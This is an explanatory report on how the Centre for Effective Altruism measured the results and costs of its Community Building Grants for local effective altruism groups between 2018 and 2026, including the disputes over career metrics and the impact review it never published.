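# How the Centre for Effective Altruism evaluated its Community Building Grants

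## What were the Community Building Grants, and what did CEA need to find out?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. People in it give to charities they judge unusually effective, or look for jobs tackling problems such as global poverty, animal suffering and threats to humanity's survival. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported that critics accuse the movement of cult-like behaviour and alarmism. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity based in Oxford, runs conferences and courses for the movement, hosts an online discussion site called the EA Forum, and supports local groups.

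A local group brings together people interested in EA at one university or in one city or country. Volunteers have traditionally run these groups in their spare time. In 2018 CEA began paying some organisers through a programme called Community Building Grants (CBG).

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published the terms of the grants on the EA Forum on 22 February 2018, in *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants*. It offered between $5,000 and $100,000, and gave priority to groups that were ready to move from volunteers to full-time paid organisers. The default grant for a full-time organiser was $35,000 for a year's living costs, plus $10,000 for the group's expenses. The organiser did not become a CEA employee. CEA normally paid quarterly, and asked for a brief report each quarter and a full one at the end of the grant.

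Erik Jentzen's *Regional EA groups should incubate more* (2026) draws on his two years as a full-time organiser at EA Switzerland. He says a typical group with one or two paid staff runs an introductory course once or twice a year, advises people one-to-one about their careers, holds a retreat and regular socials, helps student groups, and spends some of its time raising money for itself. EA Netherlands, one of the larger groups, has a team of two who support about 750 active members, around 16 local groups and a shared office in Amsterdam.

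CEA had several reasons for thinking that organisers' salaries were worth funding. Local groups were the only place where people in the movement could meet regularly in person, and CEA thought such meetings kept people motivated, brought in newcomers and passed on information that people would not have known to look for. It had also noticed that a few large, established groups seemed to produce far more than the average group. Earlier support had gone into starting new groups or giving many groups a little help each, so concentrating money on a few promising ones was an experiment. The movement also had more money than before but still lacked people for important jobs, and paying an organiser to find and encourage such people might help fill them. Later that year, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2018) stated the general hypothesis on its blog that it could have a major impact by giving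 groups significant funding.

CEA reported on the first round in its *EA Community Building Grants Update*, posted on the EA Forum on 26 November 2018. It had made 22 offers worth $623,000, averaging about $28,000. Eighteen were to pay individuals to work on their groups, and four were for a specific project or general expenses. CEA had scored applicants equally on their ability, their understanding of EA and community building, and their group's potential. It spent well over what it had planned, mainly because the applicants were better than expected, but also because it now thought the risk of indirect harm was smaller. It planned to expand if the grants succeeded. It described one possible scenario for the movement in a few years, with the equivalent of 50 full-time local organisers and more than 100 people a year going into high-priority positions from groups with a full-time coordinator.

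### The programme from 2019 to 2026

Within a year, CEA had become more selective. In *EA Community Building Grants*, published in October 2019, it announced renewed funding for many of the first groups but a higher bar for new ones, and it expected to offer only $50,000 to $100,000 in new grants before the end of the year. CEA believed that the impact of its grants varied a great deal and wanted to concentrate on the best opportunities. It had also raised slightly less than it hoped in its last fundraising round, was looking for a new chief executive, and needed staff time to write policies and support the organisers it already funded.

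On 28 August 2020 CEA stopped taking new applications, though it kept renewing grants and considered a few urgent requests. It expected to reopen in about January 2021 but did not. By May 2021 the programme was funding 16 groups. That month CEA limited it to certain universities, chosen largely for their record of producing influential graduates, and a handful of cities and countries, most of which already had many people deeply involved in EA. It asked the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), a separate grantmaking fund, to assess everyone else. According to the EA Forum's topic page *EA Community Building Grants*, CEA gave up its programme for these universities in April 2022 and passed their funding to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. CEA's programme then covered only city and national groups.

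The latest change followed a 2025 review of the programme. On 26 March 2026, CEA announced in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* that it would hand the evaluation of grants to EA Funds, the grantmaking body that houses the EAIF and had joined CEA the previous summer. CEA had concluded that the existing programme would not scale in the way its strategy required. The groups kept their funding, but CEA wound down most of the other help it had given them, such as regular check-ins with organisers. The 11 groups it named as funded in 2026 were AI Safety India and ten city or national EA groups, including those in Australia and Washington DC.

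Not much about the programme has changed since then. EA Funds began looking for somebody to run the EAIF, and its director explained in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* (2026) that the same person would oversee the Community Building Grants, with a separate budget. The Centre for Effective Altruism's job advertisement, *Head of the EA Infrastructure Fund*, says the programme also has its own grantmaking process. In September the programme was still closed to new applicants.

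Funding for groups has changed a little. Jentzen reports that some received money directly from Coefficient Giving in the summer of 2026, through a careers scheme that explicitly excludes general community building. He estimates that paid organisers worldwide amount to perhaps 40 to 50 full-time equivalents (FTE), in roughly 25 groups. That is close to the 50 in CEA's picture of 2018, although several funders now pay for them. The figure is one organiser's rough guess, and it doesn't measure what the organisers achieved.

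### A good group, a useful grant, a good use of money

To judge the results, CEA needed to know whether each group was doing well, whether its grant was the reason, and whether the programme was a better use of money than the alternatives. These questions can have very different answers, but they are easy to confuse because a group's success can seem to show that its grant worked.

Suppose volunteers have run a group in a medium-sized city for some years. CEA then gives it $45,000 for a full-time organiser, and over the next twelve months eight members take jobs in fields that CEA thinks important. Most people would say the group has done well.

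Now suppose that five of the eight would have taken the same jobs without the group, because they had already read the books or had friends in the field. The group's *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is then three jobs. The grant's counterfactual impact may be even smaller. If the volunteers would have carried on unpaid and helped two of those three people anyway, the $45,000 grant led to only one additional job.

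Whether one job was worth $45,000 depends on what else the money could have done. If a conference, or an organiser in a city with no volunteers, would have led to two such jobs, CEA should have funded that instead, even though this group flourished and its grant did some good. Judging the whole programme requires the same comparison across every group, counting CEA's own staff time and what the organisers would otherwise have done with their year. CEA had the organisers' alternatives in mind at the launch, when it said the experiment was partly meant to find out whether group leaders should go on organising full-time.

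The result depends heavily on what the volunteers would have done without the grant. If they had been exhausted and about to give up, the group would have closed without it, and the grant's impact would be three jobs instead of one. This is a realistic possibility, since Jentzen describes it as very common for a local group to go inactive when its good organisers leave. Anyone looking at the group's results would see eight jobs in either case, so CEA could only estimate how many there would have been without the grant.

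The estimate also depends on what groups would have done without the grant. In 2018, they might have gone back to relying on volunteers. After May 2021, groups outside the programme could apply to the EAIF, so for some groups the alternative was money from another funder. Comparing funded groups with unfunded ones would also have been unreliable, because CEA had picked the organisers and groups it thought most promising, and promising groups would probably have done better than the rest even without help.

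A related problem is *attribution*, which means deciding how much of an outcome to credit to one of several causes. Suppose one of the eight members discovered EA through the group and met her employer at an EA conference. If she needed both to get the job, each has a counterfactual impact of one job, which adds up to two jobs when there is only one. If either would have been enough by itself, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though she would not have got the job without at least one of them. A rule of attribution avoids such totals by dividing the credit, perhaps half to each. But a funder deciding whether to renew a grant needs to know what would happen without its money, and a half share does not measure that.

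CEA recognised at least some of these distinctions. In 2018 it planned to renew the individual grants that succeeded, and to fund more groups if the process as a whole did. By October 2019 it wanted confidence that its grants were better uses of money than the other options open to donors interested in community building. (That is a narrower field than all the things a donor might support. A programme could beat every other way of building the movement and still do less good than a health charity.)

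In the comments under the October 2019 post, a reader asked how CEA compared the impact of different grants. Harri Besceli, who ran the programme, replied that a main factor was cases where a group had greatly influenced the large opportunities a member had to do good. So CEA was looking at the group's influence as well as the member's success. But he added that CEA had judged each group against its criteria and had not yet explicitly compared the groups with one another. The belief that some grants were much better than others therefore rested on separate assessments, and CEA was even further from comparing the grants with other uses of the money.

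### Five aims for the evaluation

In the November 2018 update CEA set out what it wanted from a way of evaluating the grants. It hoped to:

- give groups clear guidance on what would count in their favour;
- make it easy for the EA community and potential funders to understand and judge the grants' success;
- gather enough evidence to decide whether to renew a group's funding and whether to enlarge the programme;
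- avoid tempting groups to work towards the metric at the expense of whatever would do the most good;
- take up as little of CEA's and the groups' time as possible.

Each of these is sensible, but no method could fully satisfy them all. Clear guidance causes the most obvious problem, because a group that knows exactly what CEA measures can optimise for it. CEA's main measure was members' career outcomes, and it foresaw several ways this could go wrong. Organisers might press people to apply for jobs that did not suit them, or steer them towards the field where they were most likely to get in, even if they could do more good in another. Organisers might also turn to large-scale outreach that could do harm, or stop helping other groups because they would get no credit for it.

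As a remedy, CEA let groups submit other achievements, which it would credit afterwards case by case, and made further funding conditional on the groups being good representatives of EA. This probably reduced the temptation, but it also gave up some clarity, because an organiser could not know in advance what an unlisted achievement would be worth. When a commenter objected to the short list of approved careers, CEA defended having one, saying that judging everything case by case would leave grantees less certain and make the project harder for funders to evaluate.

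Ease of understanding conflicts with good evidence in a similar way. In the invented city, a donor can immediately understand the claim that "eight members took important jobs" and can check it with some effort. The claim that "the grant led to one of them" is closer to what the donor needs, but it depends on a guess about how long some tired volunteers would have continued without the grant.

CEA could count jobs by asking the organiser, but estimating what a grant had changed would take more work. It would have to interview members, look at how the group had been doing before the grant, or follow similar groups that had received no grant. This would take time from a small staff and from organisers whom CEA was paying to do something else. By October 2019, assessing applications and renewals was already taking a significant amount of CEA's time. CEA closed the programme to new applicants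 in August 2020, mainly to free time for improvements elsewhere, such as in how it assessed groups and evaluated impact.

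## How did CEA decide whether a group was doing well?

When the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) launched the grants in February 2018, it said it cared more about how well a group's core members understood EA, and whether they were likely to do valuable work on important problems, than about attendance or membership numbers. It still needed some quantitative measure of how groups were doing.

In its 2018 update, the Centre for Effective Altruism chose to judge groups by their members' careers. At the end of a grant's first year, it would count the members who had reached at least the interview stage for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas, even if they were not accepted. In later years, it would count the members who went on to work in those areas.

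CEA did not explain why an interview was enough. A year is probably too short for most people to change careers, and an interview at least shows that somebody outside the group took the applicant seriously. But a group would get as much credit for a member who failed the interview as for one who got the place.

CEA focused on careers because it thought they were a major part of what groups achieved and felt it understood their value reasonably well. It did not expect careers to capture everything. When a commenter asked whether the rule assumed that members would be young, CEA agreed that younger people were more willing to change direction, but pointed out that the organisations it had in mind also needed senior managers. CEA chose the metrics itself and then asked current grantees for feedback.

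The count did not adjust for the group's influence. In the hypothetical city where eight members took important jobs, all eight would have counted, including the five who would have taken the same jobs anyway.

### Which jobs counted

CEA kept a list of *accredited roles*, which were jobs, internships and courses that it agreed in advance to count. It started from the "priority paths" of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, and broadened them somewhat. It kept the list fairly short at first because it thought removing roles later would be harder than adding them.

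A commenter, Michael, objected to this under CEA's post. He thought the priority paths amounted to reducing threats to humanity's survival, working for an EA organisation, and earning money to give away. Someone who moved into global poverty, animal welfare, mental health or climate change would therefore not count towards a group's success, although 54% of respondents to the latest survey of the movement had put one of those areas first. He feared that CEA would be rewarding groups for taking one side in a disagreement within EA, and that this could split the movement.

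CEA replied that the priority paths were only a starting point. Its first list had also covered any organisation with a grant from Open Philanthropy or from GiveWell, which recommends charities. By then this list looked too broad, because Open Philanthropy had begun funding many more kinds of organisation. CEA's best guess was that it should accredit anyone working at an organisation on 80,000 Hours' job board, which included jobs in global poverty and animal welfare, and judge other careers case by case.

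This answered much of the objection, since a job at a poverty charity could now count automatically. But CEA did not mention mental health or climate change, and it expected its explanation to ease only some of Michael's concerns. CEA also relied heavily on 80,000 Hours' judgement. If 80,000 Hours stopped advertising an organisation's jobs, a member who went to work there might no longer count automatically, however useful the work was.

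Groups could also submit other achievements, such as careers missing from the list, donations they had influenced, or help they had given to other groups. CEA hoped to learn from these how else groups were useful and to use that in later evaluations.

### What the rule might encourage

CEA knew that organisers might push people into unsuitable jobs, turn to mass outreach or neglect work that earned no credit. The first-year rule made some of this especially tempting. Persuading a member to apply for an internship took little effort, and an interview counted even if the job would have made the member miserable. Reaching more people would also produce more applicants, whether or not they understood much about EA.

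The neglected work included encouraging good habits of reasoning and a considerate culture, which CEA thought would help people do more good once they had important jobs. CEA also worried that organisers whose salaries depended on career changes might come to believe that career changes mattered most, and stop questioning the metric even after seeing evidence against it.

CEA planned to review the results midway through the grants and change the criteria if necessary. This was in addition to giving credit afterwards and requiring groups to represent EA well, which meant having a positive effect on the movement's reputation and culture.

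The condition about representing EA well probably discouraged more visible bad behaviour, such as crude mass recruitment. It would have done much less to stop an organiser from quietly steering a member towards the field with the easiest interviews, because nobody else would notice. Credit given afterwards has a similar weakness, because an organiser can report that the group helped to start another group in the next city, but a considerate culture rarely produces an event to report.

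### Opportunity and influence

By 2019, when CEA assessed the first grants, it was considering a group's influence on its members as well as those members' opportunities to do good. Besceli gave examples of the evidence CEA used for each.

CEA might use an offer of a job, internship or course from an organisation it thought effective as evidence of opportunity. It also considered whether members had well-thought-out career plans, and whether its staff had met them and been impressed. For influence, it relied on members' reports that the group had greatly affected them or introduced them to EA. CEA also considered the group's projects, how healthy and welcoming the group was, and how much it did.

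This was better than the 2018 count, because CEA no longer had to give a group full credit for a member who would have done the same thing without it. But the evidence of influence was weak. A member who first heard of EA at a group meeting might otherwise have come across it on a podcast a month later, and people often find it hard to say why they changed their minds.

CEA also relied heavily on Besceli's judgement. He conducted most of the interviews with applicants and wrote the recommendations. Two other people at CEA and two outside advisers reviewed these before he made the final decisions with CEA's executive director. He guessed that he had done 70% of the work on grant decisions, other CEA staff 25% and outsiders 5%. He thought this was reasonable for a small programme, because good decisions required a lot of specialist knowledge and having more funders make them would increase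 the chance that one of them funded a harmful project.

In *CEA's 2020 Annual Review*, Max Dalton (2020), who then led CEA, graded 86 surveyed members as weak, moderate or strong cases of impact. A reader, Brian Tan, asked how CEA chose the grades and suggested that it might be combining the expected value of what a member had done with how far the group was responsible. (Expected value is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability.) On 11 December 2020, Dalton confirmed that this was CEA's general approach, which was to multiply the expected value by the group's share of responsibility.

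Suppose Ana, a hospital administrator, plans to move to a malaria charity. CEA guesses that she has a 50% chance of getting a job there, and that if she does, she will do 80 points more good than she would have at the hospital. The points are an arbitrary unit. The expected value of the change is 0.5 × 80 = 40 points. If CEA attributes 30% of it to her group, the group earns 0.3 × 40 = 12 points.

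Each of these guesses could easily be wrong. Each row of the table changes one guess and leaves the other two at their middle values.

| Guess | Low | Middle | High | Points for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ana gets the job | 25% | 50% | 75% | 6 to 18 |
| Extra good if she does | 40 | 80 | 160 | 6 to 24 |
| Share attributable to the group | 10% | 30% | 60% | 4 to 24 |

The group earns 1 point if all three guesses are low and 72 if all three are high. None of the guesses is absurd, and a survey answer from Ana would not narrow them much.

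Comparisons between groups are just as sensitive to how much credit CEA gives each group. Another group might have four members whose plans are as good as Ana's but who were influenced less by the group. If CEA attributes 10% of each member's change to the group, it scores 16 points, more than Ana's group. At 5%, it scores 8, which is fewer. CEA probably couldn't tell 5% from 10% by asking people what had influenced them.

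The meaning of the share is also unclear. A 30% share might mean there was a 30% chance that Ana would have stayed at the hospital without the group, in which case 12 points is an estimate of the group's counterfactual impact. Or it might mean the group deserved 30% of the credit, alongside a book and an old friend, even if she would certainly have stayed without it. The annual review described the grades as based on counterfactual impact, which suggests the first meaning. CEA did not publish the scores that separated a weak case from a moderate or strong one.

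### Highly engaged members

CEA also used a measure that did not require anyone to have changed jobs. In the 2020 review, a *highly engaged* member was someone who had spent at least 50 hours engaging with EA content, and for whom EA ideas had strongly shaped one or more of these:

- their choice of charities to give to;
- their plans for a career;
- their decision to volunteer on EA projects for at least two hours a week.

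CEA considered someone engaged enough if, for example, they had read 50 articles, listened to ten episodes of the 80,000 Hours podcast and taken an introductory course.

The definition gives odd results for some people. Someone who spent ten hours reading about malaria charities and has given them a tenth of his salary ever since would not count as highly engaged, because the definition requires 50 hours. Someone who took the course, listened to a lot of podcasts and used EA ideas to choose where to give $20, her only donation of the year, would count, because there is no minimum donation. Someone who did the same reading and spends two hours a week setting out chairs and answering emails for the group would presumably count too, if EA ideas are his main reason for helping. A group could therefore raise its total by recruiting more helpers for itself.

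The definition also leaves out where the engagement came from. If someone who already meets it moves to a new city and joins the group there, that group gains a highly engaged member without influencing anybody.

Organisers counted their own groups' highly engaged members in CEA's survey of local groups. The Brown University group's reported rise from none to 37 within a year came from this survey. An organiser would rarely know how many hours each member had spent reading, or why they gave to a particular charity, so many of the answers must have been guesses. Organisers who hoped for another grant also had a reason to guess high, although CEA did not say that it used these counts to decide renewals.

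In May 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism used the number of highly engaged people to choose where the programme would operate. It picked the 16 cities and countries it believed had the most, and added India as a promising place for growth. Its sources included a survey of the whole movement and attendance at online events, so it did not rely only on organisers' counts. It did not publish the totals for each place.

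A commenter thought this was backwards. He argued that large groups already had capable organisers, so CEA should help places such as Seattle, Warsaw and Copenhagen, which might have just as much potential. CEA largely agreed about their potential. But it had chosen places based on the people already there, and about half of those places had no paid organiser, so it wanted to fund organisers there first. That makes sense if existing members need an organiser to become more useful. But CEA couldn't tell from the number of highly engaged people in a city how many more there would be with a grant, and that number could even be highest where a grant would change least.

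The same announcement said that, when assessing funding, CEA would consider the organiser's past work and plans, how engaged or promising the current members were, and the opportunities for producing more such members. CEA did not expect this to be a substantial change from its earlier criteria, but the list focuses more on engagement and promise than the 2018 rule, which put members' careers first.

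CEA still counts highly engaged members in other programmes. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, February 2026) reports that their number rose from about 200 in 2024 to about 275 in 2025 in groups that received what CEA calls scalable support. In a pilot programme for university groups, it rose from 36 to 84. The post gives the growth as 135% and 233%, but these counts imply increases of about 38% and 133%.

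Somebody seems to have divided the new number by the old one and forgotten to subtract the original 100%. The same mistake probably explains the post's figure of 209% growth in the number of people who finished introductory courses in the pilot groups. That number rose from 113 to 235, which is growth of 108%. CEA's broader claim is unaffected, because the total number of people at the same level of engagement, including those at its main conferences, grew by about 25%. These programmes are separate from the Community Building Grants, so their growth is not evidence about the groups whose organisers CEA pays.

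### The dispute over longtermist careers

Michael's worry of 2018 came up again five years later. Joey (2023), in *Effective altruism organizations should avoid using "polarizing techniques"*, argued that people in EA should not push their favourite cause so hard that they drive newcomers away from the movement altogether. In the comments on 18 June 2023, Linda Linsefors wrote that a local organiser funded by CEA had told her something worrying. The organiser's continued funding supposedly depended on scoring well on the number of people they directed towards longtermist careers. (Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future should be a top priority, and many longtermists work on risks from AI or engineered diseases.)

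Rob Gledhill, the head of CEA's groups team, replied the next day. He agreed that CEA and its funders cared about career changes, but said they also valued new institutions, partnerships with public bodies and charitable funders, and groups that were welcoming and did not use polarising techniques. On longtermism, he pointed to a post in which he had argued for promoting EA's general principles rather than an explicitly longtermist approach.

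Another commenter, Miri, had heard similar complaints from several people, including organisers. She asked how CEA would compare someone who took a job at one of GiveWell's top charities with someone who took one at a top AI charity. Gledhill mostly compared jobs with donations instead. He said CEA usually valued people's work more highly than their donations unless they gave very large amounts, and that it could not fully explain its reasoning because so many of the judgements were sensitive. He added that CEA had no fixed figure for the relative value of different kinds of job, and that he wanted to make its methods more transparent.

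The allegation is second-hand, and an organiser could easily have mistaken one part of an assessment for a condition of funding. Gledhill was in a much better position to know, but he was also defending his own team. His reply is good evidence that a group could earn credit for other things. He did not say outright whether a longtermist career earned more credit than an equally impressive career in global health.

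CEA valued at least some work outside longtermism. Its undated job advertisement, *CEA is hiring a Community Building Grants Associate*, gives as examples of success a member who joined the AI company Anthropic to work on safety, others who went into AI and biosecurity policy, and the founding of Lafiya Nigeria, a charity that improves women's access to contraception. A handful of examples in an advertisement cannot show how much weight CEA gave to each kind of work.

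Even if the allegation was wrong, the secrecy about how CEA compared careers could cause problems. Another commenter, Jason, compared the situation to a military recruiter who offers advice about all the armed forces but secretly gets credit only for people who join the navy. He saw nothing wrong with judging organisers on whether people chose EA careers in general, because anyone taking their advice could guess this, but he thought an undisclosed reward for one kind of EA career would be misleading.

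Gledhill's answer also makes it harder to tell whether, or how, CEA still used the multiplication that Dalton described. To multiply the value of a change by the group's share, CEA needed at least a rough estimate of that value. If it had no standard values for different jobs, it must have either judged each person separately or given up the method by 2023.

### Renewals since 2022

When CEA advertised for a new programme manager in 2021, it wanted that person to clarify the "success conditions for renewal grants", among other improvements. But it does not seem to have published the criteria it used for renewals from 2022 to 2026.

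CEA's web page for the programme, *Community Building Grants*, states that CEA considers only renewals but does not explain how it assesses them. CEA's *How to join the program* explains that CEA chose places with large EA communities or unusual promise. Those criteria give a reason to fund a group in Sydney or New York, but would be little help to an organiser there who wanted to know what counted as a good year.

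When it announced the move to EA Funds in March 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism said that the grantmaking process was otherwise unchanged and that it did not expect to raise or lower its standard for funding. It described neither the process nor the standard. It acknowledged that funding decisions had sometimes surprised groups, and expected that having less contact with the decision-makers could make this worse.

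*EA Netherlands* (James Herbert and mariekedev, 2026) summarises a published extract from one grantee's renewal application to CEA. Completions of the group's introductory course had risen from 36 to 87 in a year, and attendance at its conference from 380 to 517. People at the conference had made 57 pledges to give part of their income to charity. The pledges were worth about $2.9 million over their lifetimes, which the group reduced to $436,000 after allowing for what people would have given anyway. The group had also commissioned an independent evaluation. CEA is funding EA Netherlands in 2026 but has not said which of these results counted in the group's favour.

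## What did CEA publish about the programme's results and cost?

CEA came closest to publishing overall results in its annual review for 2020, which described a survey of 145 members of groups funded by ten of its major 2019 grants (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2020). CEA judged that 86 of them, or 59%, had taken significant action based on a good understanding of EA ideas. It graded 64 of these as weak cases of impact, 19 as moderate and three as strong.

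CEA described one anonymous member for each grade. X, the strong case, was a technical researcher at a longtermist organisation and had excelled in a top technical degree. X had attended more than 20 of the group's events in a year. A group retreat had led to new friends, technical workshops and careers coaching from 80,000 Hours. X thought this contact with the movement had made a career in the field more likely.

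Y, the moderate case, was planning a master's degree, then a PhD and a research career in a priority area. Y spent about 40 hours a month with the group and would probably have followed a less useful path without the group. Z, the weak case, spent four hours a month with the group. Z worked at an organisation close to EA, had pledged to give away 10% of their income, and thought they would never have considered the job without the group.

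It is odd that Z is the weak case, because Z made the clearest claim about the group's influence and had already taken a job and a pledge when Y mostly had plans. CEA must have ranked X and Y higher largely because it expected their work to be much more valuable than Z's. That would fit how it scored cases, but nobody outside CEA could check this without the unpublished thresholds between the grades.

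Fewer people filled in the survey than CEA had expected, though CEA did not say how many it had asked. It planned to send the next survey to many more people. It had also spent longer than intended redesigning the questions and was not sure it had improved them. Keen members were probably more likely to reply, so the 59% may be too high for members in general. The total of 86 may be too low, because it leaves out anyone who changed their plans but did not reply.

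At the end of 2020, CEA tried a different count, of people who had become highly engaged that year through its work. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, Q4 2020* (2021), it had found three people through the Community Building Grants, two through a student conference and six through introductory courses. CEA was only testing whether it could measure this, and had just begun to look. Three is a low count for a programme with 20 groups, and the organiser at Brown University alone had reported 37 highly engaged members. One of CEA's examples was a former member of the Cambridge group whose account of the group's influence came from a 2019 survey of members, so the trial may have counted some of the same people as the annual review.

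### What the results cost

CEA made 30 Community Building Grants in 2019, worth $874,962 in total, according to *CEA's 2019 Annual Review*. This was more than the $623,000 it had offered in the first round but much less than it had planned. It had budgeted $3.7 million that year for these grants and EA Grants, a separate scheme that funded individuals' projects, but the two schemes together gave out about $1.1 million.

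In 2020 the programme cost $1.32 million and paid for 20 full-time equivalents across 20 groups, or about $66,000 for each. One person at CEA ran it, with half of a manager's time.

CEA did not publish a cost per case of impact. Dividing all the grant money from 2019 by the number of cases in the survey gives these rough figures:

| Cases counted | Number | Grant money per case |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86 | about $10,000 |
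| Moderate and strong | 22 | about $40,000 |
| Strong only | 3 | about $292,000 |

These figures are not estimates of cost-effectiveness. They overstate the cost per case because the money paid for 30 grants, but the cases came from only ten, and the survey did not reach every member of those groups. If the ten grants cost $400,000, for example, the cost would fall to about $4,700 per case and $133,000 per strong case.

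Other problems make the programme look cheaper. The total leaves out CEA's staff costs, and the results include changes that volunteers might have brought about unpaid. If only a quarter of the cases depended on the grants, the $4,700 would become about $19,000. The figure for strong cases is especially sensitive to small changes because it is based on three people. One more would have reduced the $292,000 to $219,000, and one fewer would have raised it to $437,000.

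The cases also differ a lot in value, even within a grade. Dalton was still citing an old estimate, based on donations up to 2014, that a pledge like Z's was worth $73,000 over a lifetime. If that estimate was right and Z's group deserved half the credit, this one weak case was worth more than three times the average of $10,000. Another weak case might be someone whose plans never happened.

### Was this close to what CEA had hoped for?

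The 86 cases measure something different from the 100 or more people a year whom the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had pictured in 2018 going into high-priority positions. Y, for example, was a moderate case while still planning a master's degree. CEA did not say how many of the 86 had started an important job, or how many had changed direction within a single year.

The 2018 picture also assumed the equivalent of 50 full-time organisers, or about two positions a year for each. If each of the ten surveyed grants paid for one full-time organiser, which is only a guess, the same rate would produce 20 positions a year. The survey found 22 moderate or strong cases. This would be encouraging if most of those people later took the jobs CEA had in mind.

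### The promised impact review

In November 2018, CEA promised a full impact review for the first half of 2019, which might have settled some of this. It planned to evaluate its first grants before a new round that summer.

At first, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) wanted to finish the evaluation before deciding whether to expand the programme significantly. It therefore limited the budget to $150,000 in *EA Community Building Grants Applications Open*, its notice for a round that closed in February 2019. When a reader asked when the evaluation would happen, CEA replied that it would take place in the summer, probably around August, when most of the one-year grants ended. The delay was sensible because the original deadline would have come before most groups had finished their first year.

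In May, CEA added a note to its November post saying that the review would not be ready in the first half of the year. In July, Glass (2019), then head of CEA's groups team, wrote in *Update on CEA's group support and EA Community Building Grants* that CEA expected to complete "a deeper review" by the end of the year.

By October, Besceli no longer planned to publish an impact evaluation before the end of 2020. CEA had done the first parts but decided that raising money, assessing grants and working out a strategy were more important than a public review. Evaluating the programme and explaining the results to outsiders had also turned out to be more work than CEA expected. Besceli said it had been a mistake to think CEA could finish by August.

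The programme cost more than twice as much in 2020 as CEA had offered in the first round. CEA may have learned enough privately to justify this growth, but people outside CEA could not read the review it had once wanted to finish before expanding.

### The updates of 2021 and 2022

CEA continued to publish updates on its work with groups, but the most impressive figures were not specifically about the grants. In *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400%* (2021), CEA estimated that 970 people started an eight-week EA course in the third quarter of 2021, up from 184 a year earlier. These people came from funded and unfunded groups, and from online courses.

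The growth from 184 to 970 is uncertain even for groups in general. CEA had attendance figures for only half of the in-person introductory courses and used the median to fill in the rest. Its 2020 review also described the 184 as people who completed a course, whereas the 970 had only started one. About 81% of participants completed introductory courses in early 2021. At that rate, about 790 of the 970 would have finished, which is still more than four times 184.

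CEA mostly reported what the grants had paid for. It had approved 24 applications from organisers of 14 groups at 12 universities, for 7.4 full-time equivalents, so the average organiser worked less than a third of full time. Of the 17 universities it was focusing on, 13 now had a funded organiser, up from six the year before. CEA said that others deserved some of the credit for this. It also reported that 36% of highly engaged people lived in a city with a funded organiser, but this figure doesn't measure whether the organisers achieved anything.

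The following April, *CEA Groups Q4 '21 & Q1 '22 update* (CEA Groups Team, Rothman and Gledhill, 2022) reported that CEA had funded another 8.3 full-time equivalents in city and national groups. Some of the new staff replaced organisers who were leaving or joined groups that already had an organiser, and the 36% had not changed. The programme's net promoter score among grantees, the percentage who would enthusiastically recommend it minus the percentage who would not, had risen from +28 to +65. This suggests that organisers valued CEA's help, but they could enjoy a retreat, for example, without it leading any of their groups' members to change careers.

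The same update made one claim about results. CEA's internal analysis suggested that EA Israel, one of its strongest city and national groups, had about as much impact as EA Oxford, a strong university group. In 2019, CEA had not explicitly compared groups. But CEA published neither the analysis nor the measure of impact, so the comparison would be of little use to anyone choosing between a national group and a university one.

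A manager of the programme also wrote *Examples of success from city and national groups* after noticing that some people didn't understand what these groups did. The examples can show how a group might be useful, but not how often groups succeed, because the manager chose them for their success.

### Should CEA have published more?

In a long 2022 EA Forum post, an anonymous critic reviewed CEA's community-building work as an entry in a contest for criticism of the movement. The critic thought the 2020 survey was the most relevant evidence on the grants, but still found it hard to tell whether the programme was doing well, or whether other help for groups would have been a better use of the money. The critic wanted CEA to hire staff specifically to evaluate its work, and to publish their findings.

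The critic argued that other people who funded or ran groups could learn from the results. CEA might learn from them too, because readers would notice things it had missed. CEA had told the critic that the review uncovered problems it was unaware of, even though the critic had used only public information. The critic also thought CEA owed the movement an account of work it did on the movement's behalf. People in EA encourage evaluations of other charities, so it would look hypocritical if their own organisations stopped publishing them.

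Dalton agreed that publishing more would help others to learn and to give CEA feedback, but he was unsure that it was worth doing. Reports would take staff time, and much of CEA's work relied on information that it could not easily make public, such as assessments of individuals. He also thought CEA was already accountable to its board and its funders, who sent it criticism about once a week and appraised his performance every year. He guessed that roughly 20% of EA organisations should publish evaluations, namely those trying to prove they were extremely cost-effective and asking the public for large donations.

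The argument about funders is somewhat persuasive. CEA reported that about two-thirds of its money in 2019 came from Open Philanthropy, and a donor of that size could ask for private evidence. Smaller donors and people deciding whether to give up another job to become an organiser could not ask for it. CEA had also said in 2018 that it wanted the community and potential funders to be able to judge the grants for themselves.

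Privacy is a good reason not to publish assessments of individual members, but it does not explain why CEA left out the survey's response rate or the cost of the ten grants. Neither figure would have identified anybody, and both should have been quick to find. A full review would have been far more work for a programme with one full-time member of staff, and it might not have answered the most important question, which was how many people got involved in EA because of the groups. In the same discussion, Gledhill, who managed the grants to city and national groups, said CEA had a reasonable but incomplete idea of how many people different groups got involved, but was unsure how many of them would have become involved anyway.

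### The 2025 review

CEA's next major judgement of the programme came in 2025, when it was trying to grow the whole movement. It aimed to increase the number of people using its programmes by 7.5% to 10% that year and achieved 20% to 25%, according to its *Building sustainable momentum*. Its successes included an online event that was the largest it had ever run.

In March 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) explained why the Community Building Grants were harder to expand than EAGx, a series of conferences that organisers in different places can run to much the same plan. CEA had considered writing a standard playbook for groups, but the best groups ran such different activities that it could not find a model for others to copy. A group's impact also depended heavily on the quality of its leader, so each new group would need another good leader.

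CEA also said that a large majority of the programme's impact came from the grants themselves, so it could drop most of the other support and keep most of the value. It published no figures to support this, or to show how much a group's results varied with its leader. Its evidence about results was one sentence of general examples, such as that groups had helped hundreds of people take their next steps.

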